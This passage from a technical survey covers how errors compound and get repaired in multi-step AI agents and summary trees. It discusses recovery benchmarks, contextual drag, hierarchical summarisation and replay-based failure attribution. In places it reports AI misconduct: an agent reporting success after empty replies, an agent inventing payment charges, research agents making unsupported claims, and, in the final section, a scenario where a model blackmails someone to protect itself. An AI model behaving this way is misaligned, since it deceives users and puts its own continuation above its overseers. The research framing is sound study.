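| Steps since the error | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 | EvoCUA-32B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/27 | 15/51 | 10/59 | 11/149 | 2/167 | 3/166 |
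| 5 | 4/16 | 8/31 | 5/39 | 7/126 | 0/126 | 0/145 |
| 10 | 3/14 | 5/23 | 3/29 | 5/108 | 0/103 | 0/124 |
| 15 | 1/7 | 3/16 | 2/22 | 3/92 | 0/80 | 0/103 |
| 20 | 0/3 | 2/11 | 1/16 | 2/77 | 0/58 | 0/82 |
| 25 | 0/2 | 0/7 | 0/10 | 0/61 | 0/37 | 0/63 |

The overall rate, 102 recoveries in 2,250 cases, is far below the rate in ReInBench. This is unsurprising, because Hu and colleagues chose errors from tasks that the model kept failing and counted a recovery only if the model completed the whole task, whereas Duan and colleagues counted any error that the agent corrected.

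The combined recovery rate of the three strongest models falls from 23% immediately after the error to 10% after 20 steps and zero after 25. The agents could see only their 20 latest screenshots, so after 25 steps they could no longer see the screen that showed the error. Hu and colleagues consider this lost evidence a key reason for the final drop. That is plausible, but the three models had only 19 cases at 25 steps. If their true recovery rate had stayed at 10%, they would have had a 14% chance of recovering in none of them. The long-delay cases also come only from runs that continued that long without the error becoming obvious, so they may be harder than the short-delay cases.

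Most of the errors were hard to see. Only 19% were slips such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping a value, yet slips accounted for 33 of the 48 recoveries that began immediately after the error. The other errors were mostly misread screens, flawed plans and tasks that the agent ended too early or never finished. The models' output mentioned a possible error in only 20% to 38% of their unaided runs, and no model recovered from a planning error without a hint.

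When Hu and colleagues told the three strongest models that some earlier step contained an error, recoveries rose from 69 to 93 of 383 cases. When they also gave the step, the application and the type of error, recoveries rose to 141. Identifying the error was therefore a bigger obstacle than knowing that one existed. Even with all this information, the models failed in 63% of cases.

In 1,539 cases, the error lay in an application that the agent had since left. The overall recovery rate for these cases is the share of runs in which the agent returned to that application, multiplied by the share of those runs that recovered. Without hints, agents returned in 33.0% of runs and 10.2% of those recovered, for an overall rate of 3.4%. When agents knew the error's location, they returned in 93.0% of runs, but only 9.7% of those recovered, for an overall rate of 9.0%. Most of these cases come from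 the weaker models, so a strong model may do better once it returns to the right application.

Agents recovered only by going back to the step where the error began. Those that didn't go back edited the error's visible consequences. In one subscription audit, an agent skipped seven real payment records and invented charges at step 14. The invented figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

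Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful repairs, which raised its recovery rate from 0.4% to 10.3%. The model still never recovered from an error made 20 or more steps earlier.

### What an error message changes

A common error can be less likely to be fatal than a rare one if it produces a clear message. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) had nine models write code to operate copies of four business applications, including Slack and Google Calendar. When the models had relevant documentation, they chose the wrong endpoint (the wrong operation in the application's interface) in only 0.5% of runs, but all of those runs failed. Bugs and formatting mistakes in the code affected roughly 20% to 30% of runs, and with documentation the models recovered in 54.8% of those runs.

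Half a percent is only about ten runs. However, wrong endpoints were much more common in runs without documentation, and none of those runs recovered from one either. One likely reason for the contrast is that a bug usually stops the code with an error message, while a wrong endpoint may return a normal-looking or empty response. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to organise files with an unsuitable feature of Box, a file-sharing service, received empty replies and reported success.

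Scores also varied with how the agent responded to an error. For eight of the nine models, runs in which the agent repeated a failed call unchanged scored 11 to 36 points lower than the same model's other runs. Runs in which the agent looked up the correct value scored higher. Pysklo and colleagues caution that harder tasks may cause both the repeated calls and the low scores.

A model may respond wrongly even when the error message is clear. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, kept the text of an error fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the right response was to repeat the call. Five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases when the error appeared in the tool's output. Those five almost always responded correctly when the same error was reported in a note in the user's part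 of the conversation. Adding one sentence of guidance to the tool's output, such as a statement that the fault was temporary, also helped five of the six.

Replacing the failed call with a note, as this test did, turned out to be risky. After a permanent fault, such as a refused permission, an agent should stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 95% of cases with the original message, but in only 2% when a note with guidance replaced the failed call. When the same note was added after the failed call instead, the model stopped and told the user in 100% of cases. For models outside the Llama family, keeping or removing the call made almost no difference on average.

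Woo and colleagues then built these notes into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, success on visible errors rose by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. They found no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which scores the final state after several rounds of work. Advice to retry can also cause new errors, such as a duplicate payment when the first one went through but its confirmation was lost.

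### Errors that lead to more errors

Repair depends on how reliable later steps are, and a wrong answer in a model's context can make those steps less reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes a test in which a model keeps a running total. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number in a list and adds it to the total. The researchers filled the model's history with right and wrong answers in set proportions, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

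Accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but were no better at handling the errors in them. Asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns reduced it. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

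Reasoning does not always protect a model from wrong solutions in its prompt. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one set of competition problems, while GPT-5 and two Gemini models lost at most 7.5 points on any set. Most models still did worse when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong, and in a number puzzle their new attempts still resembled the wrong solution in structure. Filtering the wrong solutions first recovered much of the loss, but not in every case.

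The two studies' results may differ because of their tasks. A reasoning model can do a simple addition without looking at its earlier answers, but it has more trouble ignoring a wrong solution to the problem it is working on. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also reports that the damage grows with repetition. Accuracy dropped by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

The effect begins only after a first error, so it matters for trees that are supposed to tolerate errors. Suppose one model makes all three strength measurements of the bridge in a single conversation, with an error rate of 5% before its first mistake and 20% afterwards. Compared with a constant 5% error rate, the chance that all three are right stays at 85.7%, but the chance that at least two are wrong rises from 0.73% to 2.75%.

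### Repair between isolated contexts

If each node works in its own context, as in Ought's workspaces, a wrong answer at b1 cannot influence b2. Copies of one model may still make the same mistake independently, but they do not see each other's mistakes and imitate them. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own solution, whereas a vote among separate attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

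Isolation also hides evidence that later steps could use to notice an error. If leaf a passes up only "40 tonnes", the drafter sees no date that might raise suspicion, and the first stage of repair fails. Someone searching the archive at c1 might find the new regulation, but would have no reason to mention it in an answer about repair records.

A node can avoid much of this loss by passing its source up along with its answer. The table compares three arrangements for the bridge, using invented figures. Each leaf starts with an error rate of 5%. In a shared context, an error raises the rate to 20% for later leaves in the same group. A drafter who can see the source of the load limit corrects half of the errors in the limit.

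| Arrangement | Load limit wrong | Strength wrong | Record missing | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context | 2.5% | 2.75% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Isolated leaves, answers only | 5.0% | 0.73% | 0.25% | 5.9% |
| Isolated leaves, answers with sources | 2.5% | 0.73% | 0.25% | 3.4% |

With these figures, sharing everything and sharing only answers are about equally unreliable, for different reasons. Passing sources up to the parent is also risky, because a faulty argument is more likely to mislead the parent when the report is longer.

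A parent that finds an error could ask the question again in a fresh context that leaves the mistake out, but this may backfire if the first attempt changed something outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid and had another model take over. The second model got 66% of the next entries right when it received a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note contained no information. When the researchers altered the history to show the correct value as already entered, while the grid still held the wrong one, the second model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unaltered history. The truthful note helped largely because it contained the correct value, which a parent in a real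 tree may not have.

A second experiment varied the confirmation that an agent received after changing a database. When the change had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks after a false report of success, compared with 45% after a truthful report of failure. In tasks where the change added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a truthful report of success.

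A clean restart suits a node that only reads and reasons. If the node has also sent, deleted or entered something, its replacement needs an accurate account of what happened, including the mistake.

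## Errors that lower quality without making the answer wrong

Repair matters most when an unrepaired error would make the root answer wrong. If the root answer is a report, a summary or an estimate, an error often makes it only somewhat worse. According to *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), 70.3% of a sample of dialogue summaries contained at least one hallucination, a statement that the conversation does not support. Those summaries would all fail under an all-or-nothing standard, however small the mistake.

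### Expected quality loss

For such answers, the expected loss of quality is more useful than the probability of being right. Suppose a rater scores the root answer out of 100. If errors are small, the expected loss is approximately

e₁s₁w₁ + e₂s₂w₂ + … + e_N s_N w_N,

where eᵢ is the error rate at node i, sᵢ is the average size of an error there, and wᵢ is the node's weight, meaning the points that the root loses per unit of error. The table applies this to a report on repairing the town's bridge, with invented figures.

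| Subanswer | Error rate | Average size | Weight | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair cost | 20% | 15% off | 0.4 points per 1% | 1.2 points |
| Length of the closure | 10% | 3 weeks off | 1 point per week | 0.3 points |
| Date of construction | 30% | 1 wrong date | 0.5 points per date | 0.15 points |

The average report loses 1.65 points. If errors were independent, only 50.4% of reports would contain no error, so about half would count as failures under the all-or-nothing model.

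The sum holds even if errors depend on one another, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. But it assumes that how much an error lowers quality doesn't depend on which other errors are present.

In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive a similar sum for long texts. In their set-up, worker models each read one chunk of the text and a manager model combines their outputs. The system's score, as a share of the ideal score, is the product of three fractions, which measure what is left after splitting the text, after imperfect combining, and after the workers' errors. If the fractions are 95%, 96% and 90%, the system loses 17.9% of the ideal score. Adding the losses of 5%, 4% and 10% gives 19%, which is close. Like the rare event approximation for fault trees, the sum is far too high when the losses are large.

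The sum also fails when errors contradict each other. If the report gives the repair cost as €400,000 on one page and €600,000 on another, a reader may stop trusting any of its figures, which does far more damage than one wrong number. The sum fails again when the whole report depends on a single fact. If the report omits a law that forbids the repair, its accurate costs and dates are almost useless. The node that should have supplied that fact is an essential node and belongs in a fault tree.

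### Averages and sums

How much an error's size changes on the way up depends on the combining rule. Suppose each parent averages the estimates of b children, and each node adds a random error of its own. Let t be the variance of that error, which is its average squared size. If the children's errors are independent and each has variance v, their sum has variance bv. Dividing the sum by b divides the variance by b², which leaves v/b. The parent then adds its own error, so its variance is

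v′ = v/b + t.

With four children per parent, the variance is t at the leaves, 1.25t one level up, 1.31t at the next level and 1.33t after that. It settles where v′ equals v, which gives

v = tb/(b − 1),

or 1.33t for b = 4. The typical error at the root is the square root of this, so it is only about 15% larger than the error that a single node adds, however deep the tree is.

An error in one leaf shrinks by a factor of four at each level, so after five levels the root moves by 1/1,024 of the original error. *H-Mem+* (2026), which describes a layered memory for AI systems, gives a more general version for an idealised memory that averages. If a minority of the children, m out of k, change, the effect shrinks to m/k of its size at each level.

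Averaging does not remove a bias that all nodes share. If four children are each 2 points too high, their average is also 2 points too high, and a parent with the same bias adds another 2. With five levels below the root, the root is 12 points too high. If each node also adds a random error of typically 10 points, the random error at the root is typically 11.5 points. The bias is a fifth of the random error at the leaves but exceeds it at the root, and it grows with every further level.

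If parents add their children's estimates, the recursion becomes v′ = bv + t. The same tree has 1,365 nodes, so the variance at the root is 1,365t. A typical random error of 10 at each node becomes 369 at the root, which is 0.4% of the total if each of the 1,024 leaves has a true value of 100. A bias of 2 at every node adds up to 2,730, or 2.7%.

### What a summary leaves out

Random errors in an average can offset one another, but a parent that sees only summaries cannot restore a detail that they omit. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states this with the data processing inequality from information theory. If X is the original text, Z is a summary of it and A is the answer to a later question, then

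I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising can keep or lose information about the answer, but it cannot add any.

If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 0.8^4, or 41%, chance of surviving four rounds. This is the all-or-nothing formula applied to levels instead of nodes. *ConCise* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that keep rewriting their notes. Because the earliest facts go through the most rewrites, it proposes appending new notes and leaving the old ones unchanged. But the loss need not accelerate. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, if each update loses at most a fixed amount of information, t updates lose at most t times that amount.

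*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries drop exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites figures from the same work showing that compressing 2,000 facts by a factor of about 37 made 60% of them unrecoverable, and that three successive rounds of compression lost 54% of a project's constraints.

A summary can also become useless while remaining true. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) reports a test in which a system answered 1,540 questions from summaries alone and got 24.5% wrong. In 41.3% of those failures, the summary lacked the needed information. In others it was too general, as when "Sweden" became "her home country". That change would hardly matter in a biography, but it is fatal if the question is which country she comes from.

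Someone who can return to the source can recover a lost detail. In *RECON* (2025), 14 of 100 condensed passages had lost the information needed for the answer, but the search agent often overcame this by rephrasing its query and searching again. It could do so because it was searching for a specific answer and could detect that it was missing. Losses in a general summary often go unnoticed. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a method that lists the points from the source that the synthesis does not represent. The list can include false alarms, because the synthesis may cover a point in a more general statement.

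### OpenAI's book summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the best-known experiment with a large tree of summaries. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarise whole novels. A fixed procedure cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book, usually three levels above the passages. Each step shortened the text by a factor of about 5 to 10. For context, the model also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book.

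For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step of the tree. Wu and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because errors at lower levels "compound at each composition task" and lead to large errors at the top.

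The gap in ratings is weaker evidence for compounding than it seems, because the raters used different standards. Raters of a single step compared the summary only with the model's input, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get full marks. Raters of a whole-book summary had read the book and could also mark the summary down for missing the point of the story. Both inherited errors and the harder standard contribute to the gap. Rating the same intermediate summaries against both their direct input and the original text would help separate the two effects.

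A leaf summary can be wrong because the model lacks context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A parent that receives only summaries cannot check the scene. At best, it might detect that no later summary mentions an engagement.

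Other errors were omissions, such as a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build up through small hints, such as growing resentment between two characters. Every leaf summary could reasonably omit its hint, and the root summary would then miss a main theme of the book even though no single summary was bad.

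A separate test measured more directly what one merge loses. A second model answered questions about books and films using either the final summary or the longer set of summaries one level below it. It scored 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the longer set on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Giving every node the question in advance also helped. In a small check, the team found the correct answer in 29 of 100 final outputs when the nodes had the question, and in 10 of 100 when they did not.

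### Merging summaries or reading the whole text

Many newer models can process a whole book at once, which avoids merging but creates other errors. Xu and colleagues compared this approach with splitting on texts of 128,000 tokens. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-70B on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-hand column shows the best result from seven chunk sizes, a choice that slightly favours splitting.

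| Task | Whole text at once | Split into chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Summarise a text | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Identify a speaker whose name is hidden | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped most where each chunk could be handled separately. Identifying the speaker requires clues from throughout the script, and the score fell to 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens. Stronger models may gain less from splitting. GPT-4o, for example, looked up values perfectly even in the full text, though it found the right number only 33% of the time.

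The wording of the subquestions also matters. If the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, each worker has to report the two smallest numbers in its chunk. If workers are asked for only the smallest, the final answer is wrong whenever the list's two smallest numbers are in the same chunk, even though every worker answered correctly.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared hierarchical merging with single-pass summarization on 194 recent books and 151 sets of court documents. Merging gave better coverage. On a measure of how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's summary, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 42.2 on books with merging and 35.2 in a single pass. The single pass was at a disadvantage because it cut off any text beyond 128,000 tokens, and the average book was slightly longer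 than that.

Merging also added errors, at least with a weaker model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, merging lowered a score for consistency with the source from 60.7 to 55.8 on books and from 79.3 to 72.9 on court documents. With the larger model, the score dropped by 0.1 points on books and 1.3 points on court documents.

Ou and Lapata then added key sentences from the source to the summaries used in the merging steps. They checked the result by hand for one novel.

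| Method | Correct claims | Contradict the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Merging summaries | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging summaries with source sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging source sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

One book is too few to rank the methods, but summaries combined with source sentences also scored higher than either alone in the larger automatic comparison. A parent node can use the source sentences to correct a mistaken summary, and the summaries keep it from focusing on minor scenes.

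In *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026), summaries merged from separate groups also scored higher for completeness than single-pass summaries (4.30 against 3.19), but were less concise.

Reading a whole book does not guarantee a good summary either. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory. Summaries written from the full text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other works, the ones written from memory often were. The study did not test merging, and none of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still benefit from splitting a book.

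### Errors in research reports

Deep-research agents, which search the web and write a report, combine many findings in a similar way. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six of them on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. Between 9.8% and 15.1% of the agents' claims had no support in the material they had found, and another 7.5% to 21.4% cited the wrong source.

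Few of these errors affected what the agents did next. In the five agents whose plans were visible, at most 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. That figure excludes false claims that went straight into the report. For Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the original errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run.

Zhan and colleagues also found that all six agents were biased toward information they found early and information that many sources repeated. Among the most relevant material, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups of similar passages and 74.4% of the large ones. If every branch of a tree favors repeated information, combining more branches will not recover a fact that only one good source reports.

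*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts single answers with reports. When agents had to find a specific fact, errors tended to accompany wrong answers. On four benchmarks, the share of MiroThinker-30B's runs in which a GPT-5 judge found no reasoning or search error was within three percentage points of the agent's accuracy. If the judge knew which answers were right, that would explain part of the match. GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern on three benchmarks, but on the fourth it was right in 41% of runs and free of such errors in only 19%.

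For reports, the connection between error-free runs and quality was much looser. One system had 44 error-free runs out of 100 and an average quality score of 0.536. The other had 13 error-free runs, 70% fewer, but its average score was only 10% lower, at 0.480. The systems also used different models, and the first tended to drift away from the user's request, while the second tended to fill gaps with unsupported claims. Two systems are not enough to estimate how much each error lowers quality, but the result is consistent with most errors making a report worse without ruining it.

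### When small losses add up to failure

Someone eventually has to accept or reject the report, which turns a graded loss into success or failure. Suppose each node has an independent error rate of 5%, each error deducts one point, and the council accepts a report that loses at most 10 points.

| Nodes | Average loss | Acceptable reports | Reports without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 98.9% | 0.6% |
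| 200 | 10 points | 58.3% | 0.004% |
| 400 | 20 points | 0.9% | Practically 0% |

Each error alone only degrades the report, but any eleven together make it fail. With 100 nodes, this cut-off makes the tree far more reliable than the all-or-nothing model predicts. With 400 nodes, nearly every report fails, although the individual errors are no worse. Any eleven errors form a minimal cut set, so in a run with exactly eleven, all of them are fatal, because removing any one would prevent the failure.

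The collapse occurs because each new node adds its own possible loss. If the larger tree only divides the same report more finely, so that each of 400 possible errors would lower the score by a quarter of a point, the average loss stays at 5 points and nearly every report is acceptable.

When errors are dependent, the average loss stays the same, but the share of reports that cross the cut-off changes. If nodes fail together in groups of 20, each group failure costs 20 points. With 100 nodes, the share of acceptable reports falls from 98.9% under independent errors to 77.4%. With 400 nodes, it rises from 0.9% to 35.8% because more reports have no errors at all.

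## Measuring a subanswer's influence by replacing it

The weights in the example report on the bridge were made up. For a real tree, you can estimate how much a subanswer matters by replacing it and seeing how the root answer changes. This works even when a language model combines the subanswers by a rule that nobody has written down.

The tester starts from a recorded run, keeps every answer that does not depend on the chosen node, replaces that node's answer and runs all the later steps again. Language models seldom produce exactly the same output twice, so the tester repeats the rerun several times. The tester then does the same with the original subanswer in place and compares the two success rates:

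effect = P(root right, with the replacement) − P(root right, with the original).

A few reruns give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is typically off by 22 percentage points after five reruns and by 5 points after 100.

### Corrupting, correcting and resampling

The meaning of the effect depends on what the tester puts in the node's place.

Replacing a correct subanswer with a wrong one estimates how likely an error there is to be fatal, after later steps have had a chance to mask or repair it. In an error-free run of the bridge tree, replacing the load limit (leaf a) has an effect of −100 points, and replacing the repair cost (leaf d) has no effect. The result can depend on which wrong answer the tester chooses, because models are more likely to accept believable errors than absurd ones.

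Correcting a wrong subanswer in a failed run shows whether the run would have succeeded without that error.

Resampling means asking the same model the same question again and using the new answer. This measures how much the root answer depends on chance at that node. A new lookup of the load limit is right 95% of the time, so resampling leaf a in an error-free run lowers the verdict's reliability by only 5 points. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model evaluating a logical expression always gets a certain part right. Resampling that part changes nothing, although a wrong value there could make the final answer wrong.

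Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use resampling to define the *counterfactual importance* of a sentence in a model's written reasoning. Let S be the sentence, A the final answer when S stays, T the sentence that the model writes when it has to redo that point, and A′ the final answer that follows from T. Then

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ],

where T ≉ S means that only replacements with a different meaning count. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

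D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

If the final answer is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, the importance is 0.51. If the sentence is harmful and those figures are reversed, the importance is 0.37. Both values are positive, so the measure does not distinguish helpful sentences from harmful ones. Du and colleagues prefer the *advantage*, the probability of reaching a given answer just after the step minus the probability just before it. They also point out that counterfactual importance becomes noisy when a model nearly always writes the same thing, because few replacements then differ in meaning.

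The usual concept for failed runs is the *decisive error*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it for systems of several agents. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that mistake corrected. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. The definition leaves the steps before t unchanged but assumes that later steps are adjusted to be correct. Read literally, this makes even a harmless early slip decisive, because correcting it also removes every later mistake. Correcting only the one mistake and letting the same agents continue unaided is a stricter test.

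Three experts identified the decisive errors in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, by reading the records of failed runs, without rerunning anything. They agreed on an agent and a step for each of 184 cases, but were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The best automatic method identified the labelled step in 14.2% of cases.

### Lucky reruns and the placebo

A run that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded without it. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Starting again with no information about the failure fixed 6.90% of them within three attempts, while two methods that gave the system feedback on its failed answer fixed 4.29% and 3.73%. The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed, even though they had set the model's sampling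 randomness to zero.

A lucky rerun doesn't necessarily fix the original problem either. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The rerun never found the weather records, answered 30% from general knowledge, and passed the automatic check.

Chance also makes early steps look more important than they are. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and it goes wrong half the time. In a failed run, resampling the first step means redoing the second as well, so half the reruns succeed and the first step seems to have caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome. Here that is the second step, because redoing only the third never helps.

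A *placebo rerun* deals with both problems. The tester puts the original answer back, reruns the later steps in the same way, and subtracts the resulting success rate from the rate with the replacement. In the example, keeping the first step's original answer also leads to success half the time, so the step's measured effect is correctly zero.

The placebo is still needed even when the earlier steps are replayed exactly. Luan and colleagues built software that feeds a system its recorded results up to a chosen step and then lets it continue. The original failure recurred in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% of complete restarts. Some of the remaining differences came from outside the system, as when a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but was refused in the replay.

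### Repairing a failed run with one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo to test how well language models diagnose other models' failures. Small models worked as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The test included a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts, counting the original, and recovered in at most 20% of replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 systematic failures, averaging 66 steps each.

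Each of 13 frontier models read the whole run, knowing that it had failed but not why, and named one step and one replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step and carried out the new action, and the original agent continued alone. The score is

success rate after the replacement action − success rate after the original action,

with five continuations for each. The diagnosing model could not send the agent any advice, so it could help only through the action itself.

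The best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored +32.3. The order in between means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the placebo condition, the software replayed the agent's own action at a random step, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without that baseline, these successes would have looked like skill.

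In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Nine models each replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent succeeded in none of the continuations with the changed refund and three of five with the original, so this diagnosis scored −60.

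Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several separate mistakes, which a single action cannot undo. The scores across all 62 failures fit this explanation. The average was +13.4 for the 13 failures that left three or more kinds of fault in the shop's records, compared with +73.5 for the 12 in which a refund and an email were missing.

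A successful repair does not necessarily show where a failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment can fix the result. The scores also come from one simulated workplace, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Why naming the last step can score well

When a benchmark compares a diagnosis with a label, a rule can score well without using what happened in the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up too early. In such a run, no action made the goal unreachable, so there was no decisive step. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. Always naming the last step was correct in 67% to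 96% of cases on three sets of runs dominated by these failures.

Only 66 of the 596 replayed failures contained an action after which the goal could no longer be reached. The last-step rule did little better than chance on failures of this kind. It was also right in only 12% of the cases in the hand-built part of the Who&When benchmark.

The convention also penalises sensible diagnoses. A model that looked for the root of the problem tended to name an earlier step, which was marked wrong. After the researchers told one model that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that uses only a step's position.

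Scoring by repair removes most of the reward for such a rule. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. But when the last step was chosen freely, the diagnosis led to success 90% of the time, typically because a single action was missing at the end.

A decomposition tree can also fail because a subquestion is missing. If nobody asks whether an earlier repair affects the strength measurements, there is no wrong subanswer to replace, so the tester has to change the list of subquestions instead.

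### Errors that matter only together

Replacing one subanswer at a time misses redundancy, as does injecting one error at a time. Changing b1 alone in an error-free run of the bridge tree has no effect, but changing both b1 and b2 to the same wrong value is fatal.

For the bridge, testing all 21 pairs of leaves reveals the four minimal cut sets that single replacements miss. With 100 nodes, there are 4,950 pairs, which take 99,000 reruns at 20 per pair, and 161,700 triples. Starting by corrupting a whole branch at once takes fewer reruns. If the root answer is unaffected, no subset of those errors is fatal by itself, unless errors can cancel each other out.

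Failed runs have a similar problem. When two errors are fatal only in combination, correcting either one rescues the run, so each seems fully responsible. When a run contains more errors than it takes to fail, correcting any one of them may achieve nothing. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides the responsibility. Add the errors to a correct run one at a time, in random order, and note how much each raises the probability of a wrong root answer. An error's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

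φᵢ = average of [v(errors before i, plus i) − v(errors before i)],

where v is the probability that the root is wrong with those errors present. The table applies this to three failed runs of the bridge tree in which the wrong measurements agree with one another.

| Errors in the run | Single corrections that rescue the verdict | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| b1, b2 | Either one | 1/2 each |
| b1, b2, b3 | None | 1/3 each |
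| a, b1, b2 | None | 2/3 for a, 1/6 each for b1 and b2 |

In the last run, a is blamed in four of the six possible orders. In the other two, b1 and b2 both come before a and have already made the verdict wrong.

Shah tested a version of this method on an artificial three-step process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method assigned values of 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about zero to the third, compared with a correct total of 0.91. Single-step tests on the same run gave effects that added up to more than the total.

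Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every combination of nodes, which is 128 for the bridge and more than a million for 20 nodes, so Shah samples random orders. With 100 nodes, 50 orders and 20 reruns per combination, that still takes about 100,000 reruns. Shapley values share out blame after a failure, so predicting how often a tree will fail requires the cut sets and the error rates instead.

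### Content that returns and edits that models ignore

A later step may restate what the tester removed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, saw this in a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. When they resampled a sentence in the model's reasoning, the same idea often reappeared further on. They therefore kept resampling until it stayed away, and called the number of attempts the sentence's *resilience*. They then measured importance only in runs where the idea never came back:

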